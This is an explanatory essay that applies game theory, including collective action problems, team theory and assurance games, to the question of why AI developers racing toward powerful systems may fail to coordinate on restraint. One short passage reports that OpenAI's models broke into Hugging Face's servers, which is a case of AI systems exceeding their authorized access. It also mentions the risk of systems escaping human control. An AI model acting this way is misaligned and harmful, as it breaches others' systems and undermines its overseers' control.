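# Why shared survival interests may not produce coordination among AI developers

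## What do AI developers share, and what do they not know about each other?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, investors and researchers. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, support them and treat AI as a source of national power. The companies and governments also face a common danger. Many researchers think that a system far more capable than today's could escape human control, or could help someone build a weapon that kills most people. Such a catastrophe would threaten the companies' owners and the governments' citizens along with everyone else.

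Leaders of AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Some company heads have put numbers on the danger. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of about 20 percent from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, states that leaders who mention odds of this size "stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development".

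Some AI executives may fear extinction more than they say publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while Coxon hears the same people express fear. One former employee's account can't establish what executives believe, and some may talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. But even sincere, intelligent developers could fail to coordinate. As the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* explains, agents who act rationally and in their own interest can together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

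If the developers do mean it, why wouldn't their shared interest in survival lead them to warn each other honestly and slow down together?

### The shared part and the private part

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It represents how good an outcome is for each player, all things considered, as a number called a payoff. An AI developer's payoff has a private part and a shared part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the private part as commercial leadership, for which the laboratories compete, and the shared part as the risk of catastrophe.

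The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build the same split into a model of two firms. Until disaster strikes, a firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α > β > 0. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. After a disaster, both earn nothing permanently. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so the lagging firm is fully exposed to the risk the leader creates.

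In this model, a disaster hurts a firm only by ending its profits. Executives also have lives and families to lose, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would show restraint more readily if they counted the losses of the rest of society too. The assumption is therefore somewhat pessimistic about restraint.

Developers' private interests are still large. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for slower development. This doesn't prove that the worry about the race is false, but it does mean that a company can fear the race while having a large stake in winning it.

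Governments, too, can see survival as a reason both to race and to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give a state a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make a race extremely dangerous, because racing raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI systems. Still, a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence will count defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe.

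A private interest in winning can also be unselfish. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that one reason to build AI is that holding back may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Someone who sincerely believes the world will go worse if a rival wins has a stake in winning that the rival doesn't share. In game theory, this is a conflict of interest, just as a dispute over revenue would be.

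No company or government has a single mind, though the analysis so far treats each as a single player. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Coxon, on leaving Anthropic, as saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), backed Coxon on the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but believed that Anthropic was trying its best. Referring to a laboratory's "estimate" of the risk is a convenient simplification that leaves out such disagreements.

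### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described this problem early, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked with OpenAI. They consider a company's AI development responsible if most people would accept both the remaining risk and the evidence used to estimate it. Meeting that standard requires testing and a willingness to delay or drop a system, which slows a company down. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. If they all do, each ends up in roughly the same position as if everyone had been careful, but every system is more dangerous.

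Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for safety failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A large enough disaster would also cause more damage than any company could pay for, so a company that considers only its own losses will give too little weight to the worst cases.

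On a common definition, a collective action problem exists when everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each does better by not cooperating *whatever the others do*. Askell and colleagues loosen the last clause to *given what it expects the others to do*, and this lets beliefs in. Let a be the value to one company of mutual cooperation, b the value of cooperating alone, c the value of defecting (failing to cooperate) while the other cooperates, and d the value of mutual defection. Let t be the probability that the company gives to the other's cooperating. Then it is rational for the company to cooperate when

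t·a + (1 − t)·b > t·c + (1 − t)·d.

The four values represent incentives, and t represents trust. A company may refuse to cooperate because c is tempting or because t is low, and the two refusals look the same from outside.

Five factors in the inequality favour cooperation: more trust, larger gains from cooperating together, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting a cooperator, and larger losses when everybody defects. AI should be an unusually promising case on the last factor, because extinction would be a loss for everyone. But d, the payoff when everybody defects, is only one of five terms. Even when d is very low, a company has little reason to hold back if it believes that its rival will build anyway and that its own restraint would not reduce the danger.

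Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by treating cooperation as all or nothing and assuming that each company perfectly understands the other's actions and assertions. In practice, a company may defect unintentionally by neglecting safety without foreseeing the consequences, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement. Developers therefore have to overcome mistakes and uncertainty as well as the temptation to defect.

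### Four reasons coordination can fail

People who say that AI developers "can't coordinate" may mean any of four obstacles, and removing one may not help with another.

Even when AI developers know all the facts and each other's intentions, their interests may conflict because one may prefer to build while its rival holds back. For instance, a laboratory might start training its next model early because customers and investors will favor whoever leads. Better information doesn't help here because nobody has made a mistake, so the payoffs have to change.

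AI developers may also have private information, which is evidence that one developer has seen and the others have not. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models, including a more capable one it was still testing internally, had broken into the servers of the startup Hugging Face. Until a company discloses such an incident, its rivals and its government have to judge the danger without that evidence.

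The company could tell them, but a bare announcement is often what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds no one and that cannot be checked. If a company says "Our latest tests alarmed us, and you should stop too" without sharing the tests, its listeners can't tell it from a company that saw nothing alarming and said the same thing. They have to consider what the company gains if they believe it.

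AI developers can see the same evidence and still hold different beliefs because they may start with different priors. A prior is the probability a developer gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. If a test result is three times as likely when a system would cause catastrophe as when it would not, a laboratory that gave catastrophe a 1 percent probability should move to about 3 percent, and a laboratory that began at 20 percent should move to about 43 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to about 40.

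The break-in at Hugging Face had something of this effect. Amodei took it as a warning that every leading AI company should treat as its own, but acknowledged that others could easily dismiss it as one company's failure, or as harmless because nobody got hurt. More broadly, opinions about the danger vary enormously. In the figures Scribner collected, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave 10 to 20 percent in August 2026 and called all such numbers gut feeling; *The Economics of p(doom)* had listed him at about 50 percent the year before.

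It is hard to say how much of the spread comes from priors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments that speakers on each side give, traces part of it to different standards of evidence and different views on whether precaution is premature or overdue. Those differences could persist however much data people shared. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field's survey of AI experts, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Some of them may simply not have encountered the arguments, which is a gap that sharing information could fill. But people who already worry may also be more likely to read about safety.

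*Doubt about what others will do.* Developers may agree about the risk, and each may prefer that all hold back, and they may still build because each expects the others to. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave this as a reason in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." (Bessent added that if China pulled ahead nothing else would matter, which brings in conflicting interests as well. Real cases are rarely pure.)

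An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. If every developer builds because the others are building, stopping alone may benefit none of them, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two chief executives might each be privately afraid, and each might have heard that the other is afraid, without either being sure that the other has heard the same. Askell and colleagues think common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for getting cooperation started. A statement that rivals sign in public goes some way towards creating it. Each signer learns that the others share the worry, but not what any of them will do about it.

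### Two laboratories

A small example, taken from *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, has room for all four obstacles. Two laboratories, A and B, each choose either to build a superhuman AI system or to pause. The outcomes have these values:

- winning the race with a safe system is worth 1;
- losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth −1;
- catastrophe is worth −9 to both;
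- if both pause, each gets 0.

If only one laboratory builds, it wins, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's system matters, assuming the first superhuman system could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. Each laboratory has its own estimate, p, of the probability that the winner's system causes catastrophe.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how bad extinction is relative to how good victory is. The post's author considers nine a conservative figure and uses the model to find how high p must be before mutual restraint can hold, which is 10 percent with these values. A commenter replied that the prize might be far bigger, since the winner could shape the whole future and a person now facing old age and death might hope that superhuman AI would prevent both.

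The example simplifies in other ways too. The payoffs of 1 and −1 cancel, so a perfectly safe race only decides which laboratory wins and creates no net value for the two together. This leaves out the cures and wealth that safe AI might bring to both, which the profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model partly account for. Pausing is also all or nothing, whereas a real developer can slow down by degrees. Finally, p appears to be fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because how carefully developers train and test a system changes the odds. The safest interpretation of p is therefore the risk at a given standard of care.

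Suppose A puts p at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent. They can't tell from the two figures alone why they disagree. B may have seen a test go wrong that A never heard about, or both may have read the same results but started from different priors. If there was a failed test, B could tell A about it. But B gains if A pauses, so it has a reason to report a failed test even if there wasn't one. If A pauses and B builds, B's chance of winning rises from even to certain.

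## If developers had exactly the same goal, what could still go wrong?

Laboratory B had a reason to report a failed test that never happened, because it gained if A paused. Suppose instead that the two laboratories want exactly the same thing, so neither cares which of them finishes first and neither gains from deceiving the other. They can still do badly, because each knows things the other doesn't and has to act on its own.

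Economists call such a group a team. Its members have the same payoff but hold different information and choose separate actions. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization" with which a science of organizations could begin. Roy Radner worked out much of the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems* (1962), and he and Marschak set out the whole theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

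### One payoff, separate information

In a team problem, no member directly observes the relevant state of the world, such as how dangerous the next generation of AI systems will be. Each member receives a signal about that state, for example a laboratory's own test results. Each also has a decision rule, which fixes in advance what it will do after every signal it might receive. All members receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on their combined actions.

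The problem is to choose the rules jointly, before anyone sees a signal, so that the expected payoff is as high as possible. If θ is the state, y1 and y2 are the two signals, and γ1 and γ2 are the rules that turn signals into actions, a two-member team chooses γ1 and γ2 to maximize

E[u(γ1(y1), γ2(y2), θ)],

where u is the common payoff and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The difficulty lies in the brackets. Member 1's action can depend on y1 but not on y2, so the team can't simply behave like one person who knows both.

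Communication loosens that restriction. The value of a communication structure (who tells what to whom) is how much it raises the team's best possible expected payoff, and the team should adopt it if that gain outweighs the drawbacks. Sharing test results, for example, takes researchers' time, delays decisions and may leak details of a dangerous capability. Members have no reason to lie, because misleading the others would lower their own payoff too.

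### How strongly should a laboratory act on its own warning?

Let θ be the safe level of caution, on a scale where 0 is what both laboratories would choose with no evidence at all. Positive numbers mean more caution, such as longer testing and slower releases. Before the tests, both laboratories believe that θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each laboratory then sees θ plus an error of its own, and the errors are independent, also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Without seeing the other's signal or choice, each picks a level of caution, a1 or a2, and the team suffers the loss

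(a1 − θ)² + (a2 − θ)² + k(a1 − a2)².

The first two terms penalize each laboratory for missing the right level, and the last penalizes any mismatch between them. A mismatch could hurt even laboratories with the same goal, for instance if users and researchers move to the less careful one and the other's caution is partly wasted. The number k measures how much a mismatch matters.

Suppose Laboratory 1 sees the signal y1. Half of the signal's variance comes from θ and half from error, so its best estimate of θ is y1/2. Its best forecast of Laboratory 2's signal is also y1/2. If Laboratory 2 multiplies its own signal by some number b, Laboratory 1 expects it to choose b·y1/2, and the best reply is a weighted average of the caution that looks right and the caution it expects from the other:

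a1 = (y1/2 + k·b·y1/2) / (1 + k).

The two laboratories are in the same position, so we can look for a solution in which both use the same b. That requires b = (1 + kb)/(2 + 2k), which gives b = 1/(2 + k). Each laboratory should therefore divide its own signal by 2 + k.

When matching doesn't matter (k = 0), each laboratory does what it thinks is right and sets its level of caution at half its signal. At k = 2 it chooses a quarter of its signal, and at k = 8 only a tenth. For example, a laboratory with an alarming signal of 2 believes that the right level of caution is 1. At k = 2 it goes only to 0.5, because it expects that the other laboratory has seen a milder signal and will react less.

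The expected loss under these rules is 2(1 + k)/(2 + k). For k = 2 it compares with the alternatives as follows.

| What the laboratories do | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Both ignore their signals and stay at 0 | 2.00 |
| Each acts on its own best estimate of θ | 2.00 |
| Each divides its own signal by 4 | 1.50 |
| Laboratory 1 tells Laboratory 2 its signal, with no reply | 0.94 |
| Both share their signals | 0.67 |

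Two well-meaning laboratories that each do exactly what their own evidence recommends are no better off here than two that never ran a test, because the mismatch between their actions cancels whatever they gain in accuracy. If they can't communicate, the best they can do is respond less strongly than their evidence recommends. The more they need to match each other, the less each should act on its own warning, and as k grows, the best rule approaches ignoring the tests altogether. An outsider who saw two such laboratories barely react to frightening results might wrongly conclude that they didn't care.

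If both laboratories share their signals, each sets its caution at (y1 + y2)/3, and the loss falls from 1.5 to 0.67. A single message from Laboratory 1 achieves two thirds of that reduction, or 0.56. Laboratory 1 can then act on its full estimate, y1/2, because it knows that Laboratory 2 has received its signal and will choose a similar level of caution. A reply from Laboratory 2 reduces the loss by another 0.28. If each message added 0.4 to the loss, the team should have only one laboratory report.

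The gain from sharing both signals also grows with the need to match, from 0.33 at k = 0 towards 1.33 as k becomes very large. So when developers strongly need to match each other, a private warning is nearly useless and a shared one is more valuable.

The example treats too much caution and too little as equally bad, which is hard to defend when too little could mean extinction. If the loss rose more steeply for too little caution, both laboratories would start from a higher level of caution, but they would still have an incentive to match.

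### When separate improvements are enough

The solution above ensures only that neither laboratory could do better by changing its own rule while the other kept its rule. Team theorists call a plan with this property person-by-person optimal. The laboratories might do better by changing both rules at once.

Radner found conditions under which they can't. According to de Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, a plan is optimal for the team if the cost is a convex function of the actions and the plan's expected cost is locally finite and stationary. A convex cost is shaped like a bowl, and a straight line between any two points on its surface never dips below the surface. Locally finite means, roughly, that small changes to the plan don't make the expected cost infinite. Stationary means that if any member slightly changes its action, given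 what it knows, the change has no first-order effect on the expected cost.

This works because the cost follows a bowl-shaped curve as a stationary plan is blended with any rival plan, with 10 percent of the rival, then 20 percent, and so on. If the rival were better, the cost would have to start falling immediately. But the first-order effect of a small joint change is the sum of the effects of each member's part in it, and stationarity makes each of those zero, so the rival can't be better. The argument needs the cost to be smooth. On a bowl with a sharp diagonal crease, each member might be stuck when moving alone even though moving together would help.

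The quadratic loss passes these tests. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015) note in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* that, for teams with quadratic losses and normally distributed signals, linear rules that are person-by-person optimal are also optimal for the team. So no other rule, however complicated, would bring the silent laboratories' loss below 1.5.

The theorem covers laboratories that can adjust their caution by degrees. It doesn't cover a choice between building and pausing, because no plan lies 10 percent of the way from one to the other. Suppose that two laboratories with a common payoff face these values:

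| | Laboratory 2 pauses | Laboratory 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory 1 pauses** | 10 | 3 |
| **Laboratory 1 builds** | 3 | 4 |

If only one laboratory pauses, the other's system brings the same danger as before, and the world loses the useful products the pausing laboratory would have made. A lone pause is therefore worth 3, slightly less than the 4 from building together. When both are building, neither can improve the result alone, so building together is person-by-person optimal, even though it is worth less than half as much as pausing together.

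A team that must choose in whole steps also can't rely on solving the gradual version of its problem and rounding the answer. De Waal and van Schuppen point out that the best plan in whole steps may lie arbitrarily far from the best gradual plan. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) stress in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that even a continuous problem can have several person-by-person optimal plans, which no member can improve by changing only their own choices. If caution achieves little until most developers adopt it, their shared loss has two local minimums, and laboratories that adjust a little at a time can settle in the worse one.

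Radner's result also assumes that no member's action affects what another member sees, but laboratories watch each other. If Laboratory 2 can observe how fast Laboratory 1 is moving, Laboratory 1 can also use its pace to send a message, and it may do better by slowing down more than its own tests justify so that Laboratory 2 notices. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a small team problem of this type, with quadratic costs and normal noise, in which the best rules aren't linear. In 2015 Gupta and colleagues wrote that nobody knew the exact form of those rules.

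### Good plans and bad ones can both be stable

In a team, a member gains from changing its strategy exactly when the whole team does, so a person-by-person optimal plan is the same thing as an equilibrium. The best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because if a member could gain by departing from it, the new plan would be better for everyone.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, analyzes common-interest games, in which every player ranks the outcomes in the same order and, when the outcome is uncertain, ranks gambles the same way too. Once the players expect each other to follow the best plan, they need no treaty, inspector or penalty to keep them to it. McLennan applied this result to voters with shared preferences, but the same reasoning applies to laboratories with a shared goal.

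The result doesn't show how each laboratory comes to expect the other to pause. In the table, building together is also an equilibrium, and two laboratories that have always built may keep building only because they always have. Escaping this takes little trust, since a laboratory should pause if it gives the other slightly more than a one-in-eight chance of pausing. Doubt about what others will do becomes a more serious obstacle when a player who holds back alone suffers more than the rest.

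Developers with the same goal can still fail to coordinate when several plans are equally good. Suppose that one laboratory ought to study biological dangers and the other cyberattacks, and that it makes no difference which does which. If each chooses by tossing a coin, they duplicate each other's work half the time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies the general mistake behind this. An analyst who solves a common-payoff game as if one planner controlled every action correctly calculates the best achievable payoff, but loses information about which of several best plans each independent agent will follow.

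### Finding the plan is hard too

A laboratory with twenty possible test results and two options, build or pause, has about a million possible decision rules. Two such laboratories have about a trillion pairs of rules. A team would like to find the best pair without trying them all.

In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked whether two distant agents can always reach compatible decisions without communicating. If each agent has two options, a computer can answer this quickly. If one of them has a third option, such as slowing down, the question becomes NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that minimizing a team's expected cost is at least as hard as the problems in that family, even with two members, two options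 each, and costs that are always 0 or 1.

Plans that unfold over time are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) considers agents who share one reward but receive private observations at each step. It proves that even with only two agents, no method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof does not rely on the usual unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

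The proof uses a game in which the environment secretly picks two squares of an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square, and they avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent pattern. Since neither knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they worked out the entire pattern beforehand. The difficulty is that a team that acts without communicating has to prepare for every combination of things its members might separately learn.

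These results describe the worst cases, and Tsitsiklis and Athans concede that the average case may matter more in practice. They also conclude that messages that aren't strictly necessary can save a team a great deal of planning. Laboratories may well find it easier to show each other the test results than to agree in advance on what each should do without seeing them.

Team members who are allowed to talk still have to share the right information. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, tested this with AI agents on tasks built from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, they identified a set of facts that were each necessary and together sufficient to determine the answer. They compared a single model that received all the facts with a team of agents that had the facts divided among them. On average over eight models, dividing the facts lowered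 the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. When the agents had to find their facts in the original documents, the success rate fell by another 19.9 points.

Every agent had the same goal, so no conflict of interest can explain the losses. In the financial tasks, the losses arose partly because the coordinating agent asked narrow questions, which drew out only part of what an agent knew. Agents with nothing useful to contribute also made the team less successful. On a set of tax problems, when these agents had documents to read and report on, the team succeeded 21 percent of the time, and deleting their messages raised that to 69 percent. Very short messages also lowered success. In one set of legal tasks, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) increased the success rate from 55 to 79 percent, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

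Park and colleagues could train agents to work together somewhat better. In one experiment they rewarded only the final decision, and the coordinator learned to question every member of the team. It continued to do so on an unfamiliar kind of contract, but the quality of the answers there hardly changed. Another group of agents, trained on financial problems in mostly small teams, raised their score on new problems that needed four members from 33.5 to 41.1 percent.

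These gaps may not stay this large, since newer models have overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those tested. The researchers also kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts, which may somewhat favour the single model. An AI company is also very different from a chatbot with a page of a contract. Still, like those agents, a laboratory could easily hold the one test result that another laboratory needs without recognizing its importance.

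### Where laboratories are not a team

Team theory assumes that someone chooses the rules. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a central authority that works out which combinations of information the members might observe, then specifies what message each should send and what action each should take. AI developers have no such authority. A government could fill the role for the companies under its own laws, but nobody fills it for the United States and China together. Even a government would have to know what the laboratories might discover in order to write good rules, and the laboratories are best placed to know that.

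The theory also requires a common prior, meaning that the members' beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the probabilities are common knowledge in the team. Suppose instead that Laboratory 1 initially expects the safe level of caution to be 0, as before, while Laboratory 2 expects it to be 2. They then share their signals honestly. Laboratory 1 now estimates the safe level at (y1 + y2)/3 and Laboratory 2 at (2 + y1 + y2)/3, so their estimates still differ by two thirds of a unit even though they have no more evidence to share. They also disagree about which plan has the lowest expected loss, so "the best plan for the team" has no single meaning.

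Finally, real developers don't share a single payoff. Two companies could both consider extinction the worst outcome and still tolerate different odds of it, which is enough to make them disagree about when to pause. Competition divides their interests further. In the quadratic example, a gap between the two laboratories' caution hurts both equally, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm profits from pulling ahead. A company that is less careful than its rival may therefore gain from a gap that a team would want to close. It may also gain by exaggerating a warning. McLennan's guarantee also no longer applies, because one company may gain by abandoning the plan that is best for the two together.

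## How far does competition for the prize undo the shared interest?

A company gains by abandoning a joint plan and building alone only if the prize is large enough relative to the danger. The opening example of two laboratories shows how large it must be. As before, each laboratory values a safe win at 1, losing to a safe rival at −1, catastrophe at −9 and a joint pause at 0. Suppose for now that they agree on p, the risk that the winner's system causes catastrophe.

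### One race, two possible games

If Laboratory A builds while B pauses, A wins for certain, and its system is safe with probability 1 − p. A therefore expects

(1 − p)·1 + p·(−9) = 1 − 10p,

while B, which held back, expects

(1 − p)·(−1) + p·(−9) = −1 − 8p.

If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The 1 and the −1 cancel, which leaves −9p.

| What the laboratories do | A's expected payoff | At p = 5% | At p = 20% |
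|---|---|---|---|
| A builds, B pauses | 1 − 10p | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −9p | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| A pauses, B builds | −1 − 8p | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. If B pauses, A gets 0.50 by building and 0 by pausing. If B builds, A gets −0.45 by building and −1.40 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and each gets −0.45, although each would get 0 if both paused.

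At 20 percent, A would rather pause if B pauses, because winning is no longer worth the risk. If B builds, A still prefers to build, since it faces the risk of catastrophe either way and an even chance of winning is better than none. B has the same preferences, which makes this what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both pausing and both building are equilibria, and which one the laboratories reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

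The game changes at 10 percent, where 1 − 10p equals 0. This is the risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a developer prefers mutual restraint to building alone. If winning is worth W and catastrophe costs D, the threshold is

W / (W + D).

A developer who thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good has a threshold of 50 percent. If the developer thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1 percent.

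This argument comes from *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a reply to people who think a treaty is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control in a tight race would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break out would be too great. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", since a country that has stopped building can't retaliate against a rival that built in secret. The formula gives Ash's figure only for someone who weighs the harm of extinction no more heavily than the benefit of victory.

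The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, because a laboratory considering breaking a mutual pause compares winning with the status quo, and losing isn't a possible result. The fear of losing matters only if the rival might build. Ash's secret builder is therefore a good reason to worry about whether the other side is really pausing, but it doesn't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The post's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

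The example depends on losing being as bad as winning is good. Losing might instead have a payoff of only −0.5, perhaps because the loser also gets the new medicines. Two laboratories that both build would then expect 0.25(1 − p) − 9p each, which is positive when p is below about 2.7 percent. Below that level, both would rather race than pause together, so they have no shared interest in restraint for competition to undo.

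From their title, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND might seem to take the other side. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that could each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them is certain to get there first. Let G be the difference between what the first and the second country gain, x the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats an accelerating rival, and c the cost that both suffer if either accelerates. Two countries moving at the same pace each have an even chance, so accelerating against a careful rival changes a country's expected payoff by

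(0.5 − x)·G − c.

If the expected gain from accelerating is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the laboratories at 20 percent. With G = 8 and x = 0.25, for instance, the expected gain is 2, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c rises above 2.

The two models have much the same mathematics, and the disagreement is about which side of the threshold the world is on. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries set up ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the global risks. The LessWrong post argues that the threshold has already been passed, citing what company heads have said about the odds of disaster. The answer depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be relative to defeat, which neither source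 measures.

Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which countries keep choosing how to develop AI until AGI arrives and earn some income from AI in the meantime. In many repeated games, players cooperate because cheating would lose them future cooperation. That threat is weaker here because the arrival of AGI ends the game. If the prize outweighs the risk, restraint requires careful development to earn more than accelerated development before AGI arrives, and by a larger margin the sooner AGI is likely to come. At present the faster company probably earns more, so this income may well discourage restraint.

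### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

It seems obvious that a sufficiently terrible catastrophe would make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Tan's model has two countries, and either can deploy AGI first. The system is safe with probability π and is then worth V to the leader and nothing to the follower. Deployment costs the leader I, and a catastrophe costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

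leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Leading is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

If π = 80 percent, D = 9 and I = 1, leading beats following once V exceeds 1.25, but the leader expects a net gain only once V exceeds 3.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region" because a country there deploys a system even though it expects to lose by doing so. At V = 3, for example, the leader expects a payoff of −0.4, but the follower expects −1.8. If D rises from 9 to 90, the region extends from 1.25 to 23.75. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't change when the countries deploy, and only widens the range of V in which they deploy at an expected loss.

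Even a country that faced no rival would deploy earlier than is best for the two countries together, because it counts only its own loss. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until V reached 5.75.

The catastrophe cancels in the two-laboratory example too, but only in half of it. If B is going to build, A gains

−9p − (−1 − 8p) = 1 − p

by building as well. The 9 has gone, and p remains only because the prize is worth nothing if the winner's system is unsafe. If catastrophe were a hundred times worse, at −900, A's gain would still be 1 − p. But if B is going to pause, A's gain from building is 1 − 10p, and at −900 it becomes 1 − 901p. The risk threshold falls from 10 percent to about 0.11 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal when the rival might pause, and not at all when the rival will build anyway.

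Tan compares leading with following but does not consider the case in which neither country deploys. In the suicide region the leader expects a loss, so a country that was sure its rival would not deploy would also hold back. Tan explicitly treats the opponent's acceleration as the default and contrasts this with RAND's model, in which the race has not yet begun.

There is a good argument for treating the rival's move as given. Suppose each country expects the other to deploy as soon as V reaches 3.5. Each would then rather deploy slightly earlier than be the follower. Knowing this, each would want to go earlier still, until V is down to 1.25 and there is nothing to gain from being first. An understanding to wait can unravel in this way even though neither side wants to deploy today. The unravelling stops only if there is some reason to think that the rival will still be waiting beyond this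 month.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it, partly because they think the benefits of winning may be overestimated. They also object to treating the rival's behaviour as fixed, because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a country that races because it thinks its rival's race is inevitable may be helping to cause that race.

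Tan makes the same assumption in predicting that "warning shots", or disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race. If the winner still gets everything, such a disaster doesn't change how leading compares with following. But it could change what each country expects the other to do, which might be enough to slow the race in an assurance game.

Catastrophe re-enters Tan's calculation as a reason to race when a country believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. The advantage of leading then grows by D times the difference in safety. If D is 9 and a country puts the chance that its own system is safe at 85 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, this "saviour premium" adds 0.9 to the case for going first. The more a developer fears catastrophe, the larger the premium. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who may all be sincere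 but can't all have the safest system.

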